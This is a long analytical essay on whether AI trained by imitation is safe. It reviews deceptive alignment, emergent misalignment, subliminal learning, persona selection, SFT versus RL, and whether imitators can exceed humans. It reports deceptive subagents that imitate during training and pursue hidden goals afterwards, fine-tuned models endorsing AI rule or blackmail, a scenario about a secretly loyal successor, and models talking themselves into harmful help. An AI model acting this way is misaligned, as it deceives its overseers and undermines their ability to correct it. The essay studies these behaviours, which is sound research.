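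A defender of Krueger could add that neural networks don't compare finished explanations in this way. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, so it would contain an unlimited planner for part of its training. Cohen and Hutter answer that training rewards a model for fitting the data, not for resembling a model that fits. If a small change would produce a better explanation, an advanced learner will probably make it. The planner could also do little in the meantime, since its outputs during training are used only to calculate the loss. The planner would be dangerous if developers used the half-trained model, or if it could influence its own training.

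### Imitating only until training ends

Hubinger and colleagues described this last possibility in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitators by comparing two networks. One predicts what a person might do in a given situation and outputs that. The other contains a subagent with its own goal, which believes that it is part of a program running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training change its parameters, and that its outputs after training affect the world. The subagent imitates people during training so that training doesn't change its goal, then pursues that goal afterwards. Both networks fit the training data equally well, so the loss can't be used to distinguish them.

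Cohen and Hutter think readers have taken more from the original paper than it contains. Its examples are about RL, and it argues only that deceptive alignment could happen.

They then question where the three beliefs would come from. Training keeps a component because it improves the predictions, and for that the component only needs to model the computation up to the next output. It doesn't need to model a world that continues after the next update to its parameters, or to have a view about which later computations count as itself.

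This reply was probably stronger when fewer people wrote about language models. The internet text used to train an imitator now includes a great deal about how developers train and release such models, so it contains the information needed to form the three beliefs. A component would still have to apply this information to itself and choose its outputs accordingly.

Cohen and Hutter also reply that training would gradually remove the subagent. To do well in training, the network must contain a part that works out what a person would do, which they call the subimitator. Because the subagent only approves the subimitator's answer every time, they argue, training should replace it with something simpler that always approves, or reuse that part of the network for a more helpful purpose, such as spotting exceptions.

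A simple model makes it possible to check this. Let q be the probability that the subimitator gives to the recorded action. Suppose the subagent passes on the subimitator's answer with probability g, and otherwise does something no person would do. The recorded action then has probability gq, and the loss is

log(1/g) + log(1/q).

Let g = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) be the probability that the subagent approves, where z is one of its parameters. The slope of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − g). When the subagent approves 90% of the time, the slope has a size of 0.1 and training pushes firmly towards more approval, but at 99.9% the size is only 0.001 and training hardly pushes at all.

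In this model, training corrects only behaviour that shows up during training, so it does not correct a subagent that always approves and whose goal makes no difference there. But nothing protects that goal either, because most training methods favour simpler networks, which tends to remove parts that do nothing, and updates made for other reasons may overwrite them. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings, it will gradually lose the ability to recognise artists as its parameters specialise in pictures.

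Cohen and Hutter use this comparison for the hardest case, in which the subagent and the subimitator share parameters. The comparison is imperfect because recognising artists is a whole skill that goes unused, whereas a deceptive subagent could share most of its machinery with the imitation of people, who also make plans, keep secrets and wait for the right moment. Only the goal and the test for whether training is over would go unused, and these might take up very little of the network. They call their argument here "not a knockdown argument" and say they trust arguments more when they don't depend on the design of the network.

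The simple model also poses a problem for the argument that a subagent could hide during training, because the subagent first has to form. If it initially withholds approval in one case out of ten, training quickly pushes it to approve. If it always approves from the start, it doesn't improve the predictions, so training doesn't favor its formation. In RL, training can favor a component that pursues goals because it raises the score. With imitation alone, it is much less clear why a component would form with a goal that the imitated people don't share. This seems a better reason to doubt the scenario than the claim that training would later remove the subagent.

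### The same behaviour for different reasons

An imitator can match a person's behaviour without sharing the person's reasons, even if it contains nothing deceptive. Two clerks may both refuse bribes, one because she is honest and the other because the supervisor is watching. Their records look the same until the supervisor is away. Training on behaviour can't determine which kind of process the imitator has learned. This matters most if people want to run the imitator for much longer than any test, or build a larger system out of many copies.

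One design for dealing with this hands control back to a person in unfamiliar situations. It assumes an idealised imitator that keeps a list of hypotheses about how the person acts, gives each a weight, and averages their predictions. Before each action, the imitator calculates how much it expects to learn from watching the person choose. If that amount is more than a small number ε, the person takes over.

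The expected learning here is the weighted average, over all hypotheses, of the KL divergence from each hypothesis's predictions to the imitator's. No term in that average can be negative, so if the true hypothesis has weight w and the imitator acts alone, the KL divergence from the person's predictions to the imitator's is at most ε/w. With ε = 0.001 and w = 0.1, it is at most 0.01.

The weakness is that nobody knows w. If the true hypothesis has a weight of one in a million, the limit is 1,000, which guarantees nothing. Ordinary neural networks also don't keep a list of weighted hypotheses, so engineers would have to approximate the calculation. With a bad approximation, the AI could call the person too often, which is merely expensive, or too rarely, which could be unsafe.

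### Safe people in unusual positions

Even a perfect copy of a person might not be safe, because people aren't safe in all circumstances. Some researchers call the resulting difficulties human safety problems. Our habits and institutions developed among people who think at about the same speed, live one life each and can be outvoted. An imitator's circumstances could be different. A thousand copies of one clerk, each running at ten times human speed, would do 10,000 years of work in a year. They might supervise one another, lose their memories between tasks, or work out from the evidence that they are copies. No clerk has been in this situation, and a real one might panic or become ambitious.

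Developers can choose well-adjusted people for an AI to imitate, and it is hard to imagine such people killing everybody, however strange their situation became. Employers and governments have long experience of managing people, and an AI that imitates people should have similar abilities and motives. Its operators would also control what it sees and what rewards it gets, which would give them far more influence than any employer has.

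Power over others has corrupted people before, and whoever runs a large workforce of obedient, fast and sleepless copies would have it in a much more complete form. The copies would also share the same blind spots, so an argument or trick that misled one could mislead them all. These are reasons to worry more about tyranny and large, correlated mistakes than about extinction. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion could therefore be correct and still leave out much of what could go wrong with imitators.

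### When the demonstrator is a machine

All four premises are about people, but much of the text that current models learn to imitate comes from other models. For instance, models wrote most of the example answers used to train Tülu 3, and web pages increasingly contain machine-written text that isn't labelled as such. If the model that wrote the text had been through RL, the third premise no longer applies, because an action can imitate that model very well even if it is a poor imitation of any person.

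Machine-written text also weakens the answer to Branwen. Cohen and Hutter relied on human authors being unable to write a working plan for taking over the world. A more capable AI might be able to write one, and so might an AI that imitates its writing well.

How much this matters depends on what the machines wrote. A student model that learns from a teacher model's polite letters and tidy code mostly picks up politeness and tidiness. But Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer gives a reason to expect this, because it rests on what people are like. Someone would have to find out what the teacher model is like instead. The argument also no longer applies if a system keeps learning by some other method while in use. Developers could make the argument apply again by freezing the imitator after training and using only text that they know people wrote, but they would have to leave out a growing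 share of what has been published since language models came into wide use.

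## What experiments show about models trained by imitation

A company that trains its letter program on good replies hopes it will also behave well in situations those replies don't cover. Researchers have mostly tested this idea in reverse, by training models on bad or peculiar examples and measuring how far the effects spread. Other language models wrote nearly all of these examples, so we can learn more from the results about imitating models than about imitating people.

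### Bad examples in one narrow area

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some of these answers endorsed rule by AI or extremist politics. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the data presented as educational. The second control suggests that the effect depends on what the answers imply about whoever gives them, not just on the insecure code.

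In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 questions chosen to bring out misaligned behaviour. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice, which a supervisor is more likely to miss, produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

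In these experiments, a model wrote the bad answers on request, so they were all bad in much the same way. Human archives vary more. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. With mixtures of correct and incorrect machine-written answers, the outcome depended on the proportion of incorrect ones, so an archive in which a few clerks misled customers is a much milder case than one in which all of them did. The result on human text is the most relevant to the theoretical argument that imitators of people are safe, and it is fairly reassuring.

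It is also unclear how often fine-tuning on bad data has such broad effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the models had almost finished learning the narrow task. Stopping training at that point prevented it and kept 93% of the task performance on average. With medical data, however, early stopping prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in only 67% of cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that part of the effect may be forgetting, since training a safe model on any unfamiliar data may weaken what it learned before. It also suggests that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) may matter as much as the content of the data.

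The damage is easy to undo, at least on these tests. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by training the model on 200 harmless examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that good examples of almost any kind worked, whatever had caused the misalignment.

They also tested how misalignment spreads across three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained each model on bad answers from one of the twelve combinations of subject and task, then tested it on all twelve. Misalignment generally spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a model trained on misleading replies to customers about refunds would be more likely to mislead customers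 about insurance than to write misleading summaries of refund cases.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

The examples in those experiments had faults that were obvious, or that at least an expert could have found. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can also pick up a teacher's traits from data with no apparent connection to them, which they called subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on those lists sometimes shows a preference for cats too. According to Askin and colleagues' summary, students also inherited misalignment from a misaligned teacher's number lists, code or written reasoning, even after filtering.

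The effect is less mysterious if teacher and student began as the same network. Let θ₀ be the parameters they started with, and let the teacher's parameters now be θ₀ + d, where d is a small change. On any given prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply by d:

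dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. Copying number lists can therefore move the student along d, the direction that made the teacher favor cats. The calculation covers only one small step, and it doesn't establish whether the trait will become noticeable.

A clerk and a letter-writing program share no starting parameters, so the calculation gives no reason to expect the program to pick up the clerk's taste in pets from letters about invoices. The clerk's traits would have to leave some pattern in the letters that the program could learn in the ordinary way. Subliminal learning is therefore mainly a hazard of copying another model, especially a closely related one.

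The hazard may also be specific to particular training methods. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so a result from open models can't establish what caused the effect in those models.

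Askin and colleagues, who also used LoRA, compared three ways of learning from a misaligned teacher on harmless prompts. In the first, the student copied the teacher's answers. In the second, it matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word in those answers. The third was on-policy distillation, which uses the student's own answers. Misalignment passed to the student in all three, more strongly in the second and third than in the first, so on-policy distillation does not protect against a bad teacher. With the teacher fixed, changing the data changed how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined where it was strongest.

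Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) studied inherited traits in a model closer to a commercial product. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, used blackmail in a highly contrived scenario, and expressed distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong. To find the source of these behaviors, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 prompts with answers from different teachers. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when they came from the training data of Olmo, an open model. Distress depended much less on the choice of teacher.

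Deleting the suspicious examples hardly helped. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts with answers from Olmo's data, the date confusion went away, but when they dropped the prompts, it remained. The same was true of blackmail and the roughly 5% of prompts with role-play in an answer. Replacement gives the student a different answer to copy, but after deletion it has to generalise from the teacher's other answers. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not start from the same parameters. The habits may have come from milder forms of the same behaviour in the remaining answers. If so, a person's habits could survive filtering too, although every teacher in this experiment was a language model.

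### What people have written about AI

Pre-training is the stage of a language model's training that still relies heavily on human text. That text includes many stories and warnings about machines that deceive their makers, so a base model told that it is an AI assistant might write as a deceptive machine would.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other non-human intelligences. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations chose the misaligned action (third model) or the aligned one (fourth model). The researchers then told each base model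 that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
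| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Only the comparison between the first two rows concerns what people had written about AI. Removing that text lowered the rate by 14 to 18 percentage points, so models that imitate human writing seem to also imitate what people expect from machines. The larger fall in the last row came from text that other models wrote for the purpose. The rate also fell in held-back scenarios, so the models had not simply memorised the right answers. The documents about misaligned AI had no effect there.

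All four models then had the same post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with training on preferences. When also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose training data included documents about aligned AI still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model whose data included documents about misaligned AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has already learned to recognise it. However, adding the same kind of documents only near the end of pre-training did produce a lasting increase in misalignment.

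These models were small and were tested on questions with two options, and the researchers did not repeat the runs with different random seeds because training was too expensive. The post-training included no reinforcement learning with automatic checks. A model that picks the honest option when answering a question might act differently while carrying out a long task. Better role models in pre-training also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

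### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a theory that covers many of these results. On this theory, a language model learns during pre-training to simulate a large range of characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, because predicting what people write requires some account of their beliefs, aims and habits. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

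The theory predicts that training on an answer y to a prompt x will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

A strict form of the theory treats fine-tuning as an update on evidence. The weight of a character c after training on n examples is then

P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) · P(y₁ | x₁, c) · … · P(yₙ | xₙ, c).

Suppose the odds initially favour a careful programmer over a saboteur by 999 to 1. The careful programmer leaves a security hole in 5% of programs and the saboteur in 90%. Each insecure example multiplies the odds for the saboteur by 18, so three examples put the saboteur ahead by nearly 6 to 1. But if the user asked for insecure code, both characters would provide it, so the odds would not change. This matches the control with educational code. It also explains inoculation prompting, in which developers add a request for the bad behaviour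 to the training prompts so that the behaviour no longer implies a bad character.

Studies of networks' internal activity also suggest that fine-tuning draws on characters that were already available to the model, many of them originally from human writing. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature that had become more active also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions associated with character traits form early in pre-training and can still steer the model after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026)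 found that base models encode emotion as clearly as their post-trained versions do.

Other results fit less well. On the strict version, the character should begin to change with the first few bad examples, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that misalignment came after the narrow task was nearly learned. Inoculation prompting also works less completely than the calculation implies. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time when the inoculating words reappeared at test time, or about 12% if it had trained on its own answers instead of another model's. If those words had fully explained the bad behaviour, they should not have brought out a bad character later.

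Askin and colleagues also trained a small network on strings of invented symbols, where "aligned" and "misaligned" were arbitrary names for two equally valid kinds of answer. Training it to give "misaligned" answers on one task changed its answers on others. Its training data contained nothing about people or machines, so "misaligned" behaviour can spread between tasks even when a model has learned no characters to imitate. Part of emergent misalignment may be ordinary generalisation of this kind. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* similarly suggests that the persona explanation may describe correlations more than mechanisms.

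Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona in the training text would count against their theory. They make an exception for errors such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", which they attribute to the limits of the underlying network, much as an author's ignorance can make a clever character say something foolish. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a critic has to show that strange behaviour came from something other than incompetence. The theory would be easier to refute if its supporters named in advance the character that a new dataset should bring out. For example, both careless and malicious programmers write insecure code, and the theory does not determine which of the two training will favour.

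Stronger evidence against Marks and colleagues' theory would be a goal that the network pursues independently of the Assistant. In one of their experiments, the text described a coin flip that would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and a harmful one it tends to avoid. When the model was asked to continue the user's words instead of the Assistant's, it predicted the side leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model gave each side a probability of about 50%. Post-training had therefore also changed how the model predicted text outside the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's traits may leak into these other predictions, but the result is also consistent with a network that has acquired preferences of its own. They don't claim to know how much of a model's behaviour their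 theory explains, and they expect that much larger amounts of RL could make it explain less.

If the theory is broadly right, a model can imitate human writing very well and still behave badly, because many of the people in that writing behave badly. Its safety would depend on which character the later examples lead it to adopt.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RL

RL can also cause emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues used RL to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned. Their fine-tuning experiments started from a different model, so comparing the results can't show which method is safer.

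*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) made a more direct comparison by measuring how harmful models' answers were before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning raised the harmfulness scores substantially, while RL with automatic checks left them close to where they had started, though the statistical test may have missed a small change.

The cause may lie in what the examples contain. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with long written reasoning and found that they became more willing to help with harmful requests. Training on the same problems and solutions without the long reasoning had a much smaller effect. Before training, 6.3% of the responses to harmful requests contained passages in which the model talked itself into helping. This rose to 67.3% after training with the reasoning and 31.0% after training without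 it. The paper's tentative explanation is that the examples taught persistence, and that the models then treated their own refusals as obstacles to work around. The examples contained nothing malicious, and a person who wrote out long solutions might teach the same habit.

Examples chosen for safety don't reliably solve the problem. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared several sets of safety examples for reasoning models and found consistent gains from only one. The others helped little or made matters worse.

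The newest comparison, from June 2026, uses much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the supervised fine-tuning from Gemini's normal training, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through RL and other stages. The comparison covered rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals, responses to dilemmas about aligned behaviour, and a programming exercise in which the model could cheat on a timing test, among other measures. The two versions performed similarly throughout, which the researchers had not expected. They warn against applying the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

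Gemini's fine-tuning examples were meant to shape the whole product, including when it should refuse, while the mathematics solutions in the earlier comparisons contain no such guidance. A developer's choice of examples may therefore matter more for safety than whether the final stage is imitation or RL.

The Gemini result still doesn't separate the effects of imitation from those of RL, since a student may copy behaviour that its teacher learned through RL. In its work on filtering, Google DeepMind pointed out that once a teacher has learned a behaviour through a method such as RL, it is easier to pass that behaviour on to later models.

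## Whether imitation can reach and exceed human ability

A company won't use a safe letter program for long if a competitor's riskier one writes much better letters. The safety argument for imitators therefore matters in practice only if imitation can produce systems that people want to use. Whether a copy can be better than the original, which people commonly doubt, depends on what "better" means. A system could outdo people by working faster, knowing more than any one of them, making fewer slips, or having ideas that nobody has had before.

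### Faster and broader than any one person

Speed is the easiest advantage for an imitator to gain, because many fast copies can work at once, even if none writes a better letter than the clerk it imitates.

Speed can also improve quality, but only if somebody can recognise a good result. Suppose an imitator solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct solution.

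An imitator of many people can also know more than any of them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, worked out when this happens. For two experts, a and b, let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be how well each answers question x, and let g_a(x) and g_b(x) be the chance that a piece of training text about x came from each. The imitator can beat both experts only if the average over the test questions of

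[r_a(x) − r_b(x)] · [g_a(x) − g_b(x)]

is positive. In other words, people have to write more about the things they know best.

Suppose one clerk answers 90% of refund letters correctly but only 40% of delivery letters, and another clerk has the opposite strengths. If the two kinds of letter are equally common, each clerk gets 65% right overall. An imitator trained on equal amounts of each clerk's work on each kind of letter also gets 65%. But if each clerk wrote 80% of the replies in their own speciality, the imitator gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%.

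Abreu and colleagues tested this with facts about fictional people and places, divided into 5,000 areas. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs written by simulated experts, each of whom knew as little as 1% of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew.

### Fewer mistakes than the players it copied

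The best-known demonstration of an imitator beating its demonstrators comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of Lichess games between players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next characters in the record, without seeing a board, the rules or a reward for winning. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

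The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move as often as it predicts a player would. Near 0, it almost always picks the move it considers most likely. Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator can't beat its best demonstrator at a temperature of 1, if all the demonstrators are equally likely to face each position. Its behaviour is then the average of theirs, and so is its expected reward, which therefore can't be higher than the best demonstrator's.

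A low temperature turns this average into something like a majority vote. Suppose players find the right move in 40% of games and make each of six different mistakes in 10%. An imitator that copies these frequencies is right 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most popular move is right every time. But if half the players make the same mistake, the second imitator makes it every time. For this to work, the demonstrators' errors have to differ, and the right answer has to be more popular than any single wrong one.

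Lowering the temperature of the chess models helped mostly in a few important positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, it raised the average chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move, but in some positions the gain was more than 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve on its players because their moves were less varied. They say that a player rated 1000 may be a noisy version of one rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. They could measure variety only in positions that came up often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

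The effect can be very large when errors are independent. In one of Abreu and colleagues' experiments, each of 100 simulated experts knew only 20% of the facts, yet the model trained on them answered over 80% of questions correctly. Real clerks learn from the same manual and from each other, so their mistakes are less independent than those of the simulated experts. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

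### Combining what people know

The remaining way to exceed people is to have new ideas. The mildest case is answering a question that no single expert can, because it requires facts known to different experts. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that each required two such facts. A model that had to answer immediately got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Writing down the intermediate step raised accuracy to over 60%, because each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

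A lot of useful work consists of such combinations. But Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. People usually discover new skills by working on a problem for months or years and changing as they do. Whether an imitator can copy that process is more controversial than whether it can copy the results.

### Copying a person who learns

Continual learning is the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that most current AI systems lack it, since a language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers can give the model a file of notes, but its weights (the parameters set by training) stay fixed.

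Sceptics argue that a system with fixed weights can't copy a process that works by changing its own weights. Their analogy is a chess program that learns by playing against itself, adjusting its weights after each batch of games. Suppose somebody records its progress from beginner to a rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level, and trains a language model to predict every move in the record. If they then freeze the language model's weights and ask it to continue the record, will its play keep improving to 3500, as the original program's might? Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 2500 scores about one point in 317 games against a player rated 3500, so a continuation that reached 3500 would have to show a great deal of chess skill that is not in the record.

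An ideal predictor that considered every possible program would succeed, because one of those programs is the chess program's own learning algorithm. A real network considers far fewer possibilities, and its fixed weights would have to reproduce the effects of millions of updates to a different network, each building on the last. The sceptics think the only practical way to find out what those updates do is to carry them out, but then the system would be running the learning algorithm instead of imitating its results.

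They apply the same reasoning to people. A model can imitate a clerk as she is today, and perhaps as she will be after a month's training in insurance. But it can't imitate the years of learning that might lead her to a better way of handling claims than anyone has thought of.

In a thought experiment that illustrates the claim, developers train a language model on text without linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, or anything that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the finished model's prompt. The sceptics predict that the model won't be able to solve hard problems that the textbooks don't cover or add to the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. The sceptics argue that the model can build only so many new ideas on top of one another, because it passes the whole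 text through the same fixed number of layers each time it produces a word. A student is also baffled at first, but her brain changes as she studies, while the model's weights stay fixed as it reads.

One reply is that the model can write notes. It might work out in its last layers that a matrix is a rule for turning one list of numbers into another, and write this down. Its first layers can then use that sentence when the model produces its next word, so the chain of reasoning can be much longer than the number of layers. With enough training, a model might learn to write explanations that suit it well. The sceptics answer that if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to this model in one pass, its own notes can't either, because they are just more text for it to read.

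As far as the public debate shows, nobody has run the experiment. The sceptics' answer seems too strong in principle, because a note can reduce the work needed in the next pass even if it doesn't explain the whole subject. They may still be right in practice, because training may not produce a model that finds a suitable set of notes, even if one exists. But many jobs require much less new learning than inventing a branch of mathematics.

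Another reply is that weights must change, but that this doesn't rule out imitation. People learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. Designers could build a system that updates its own weights while it works, and train it so that both its behaviour and the way it changes match a person's. The usual objection is that any continual learning added to an imitator needs its own objective, and pursuing that objective could undo whatever made the imitator safe. In this proposal, however, the overall objective is still imitation, which includes imitating how a person learns.

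This would preserve more of the safety argument for imitators than adding a separate reward would. But it is much harder than current imitation learning, because the designers need a family of learning methods that includes one close to a person's, and enough records of people learning to identify it. Even a successful imitation might drift after 1,000 years of simulated work, because no person has ever lived that long.

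Some researchers have trained networks on the training histories of RL systems and reported that the networks learned how to learn. A convincing test would end the history while the RL system is still improving and check whether the network goes on to do better than anything in it. A network that quickly matches the RL system's best score may only have learned that system's final strategy.

### How much RL can add

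Current models combine imitation with RL, so their abilities don't directly show what imitation alone can do. One way to separate the two contributions is to count how much information each method supplies, as the philosopher Toby Ord did in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

During pre-training, every token gives the model something to learn. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a token still provides about 3 bits once the model can predict most text well. In RL with a pass-or-fail check, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result provides on average

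−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is one half, and only 0.08 when p is 99%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 1 bit, compared with about 30,000 bits from the same amount of pre-training text. For a long task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is about 3 million to one.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less. Ord notes that partial credit could raise the limit for RL, and that some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a careless comment on a discussion board contains plenty of information, most of it useless, whereas it is nearly always useful to know whether a solution worked. He suspects that language models get their breadth from pre-training, and that RL produces deep but narrow ability. Google DeepMind's Go program, for example, was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses.

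People who credit imitation with most of a model's ability make a similar calculation about success rates. Consider a particular solution of 100 tokens, with 50,000 possible tokens at each position. Choosing tokens at random would produce it with a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁵⁶¹. If pre-training raises the chance to 1 in 1,000 and RL raises it to 90%, pre-training has supplied about 1,551 doublings of the probability and RL about 10. These people also point out that reasoning models still mostly reason in readable language, although the reward usually depends only on the answer. They conclude that RL can't have completely changed the models.

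Neither point shows that RL is unimportant. Most of the 1,551 doublings go into producing grammatical text about the right subject, and a program that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is useless for most purposes. Reasoning may also stay readable because language is a good medium for it.

### Whether RL creates abilities or brings them out

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small base model, and the same model after RL, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. RL raised the share of correct answers from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the RL model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL model always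 did, recovered 35% on its own.

The base model could do most of the writing, but it needed help with a few tokens. Those tokens had large effects because everything written after them depended on them. For example, solutions became almost twice as long. The experiment also relied on the RL model at every step to decide when to intervene, so it doesn't show that the base model could have improved this much alone. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit.

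*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 at least once when the researchers sampled 64 answers to each. In a longer run, though, another 2,000 steps of RL raised accuracy from 30% to about 41% on a lenient measure, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

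Other researchers have found that RL adds abilities that repeated sampling doesn't reveal. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the studies' results differ because their tasks differ in difficulty. In its controlled experiments, RL improved pass@128 only if pre-training had not already covered the task heavily and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar view.

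Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates abilities by improving steps that the model can already perform and joining them into longer solutions. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, or effectively never. If RL raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. This is a new ability if we judge by the whole problem but not if we judge by the individual steps, and the whole problem matters more to a company deciding whether it can do without RL.

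### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026, language models produced results on open mathematical questions. One was the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. These results are evidence against the claim that a system with fixed weights can only repeat what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence against the sceptics of continual learning, who doubt that such a system can build up a large body of new concepts, because mathematicians with the right background could follow the unit distance result using ideas they already had.

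The results don't settle what imitation alone can do either, because the models had also been trained with RL. A fairer test would give the same open problems to the base versions of those models, allow them a very large number of attempts, and check each one with a proof checker. If the base models never succeeded, RL might have contributed the new ideas, or it might only have made the models reliable enough to finish long proofs.

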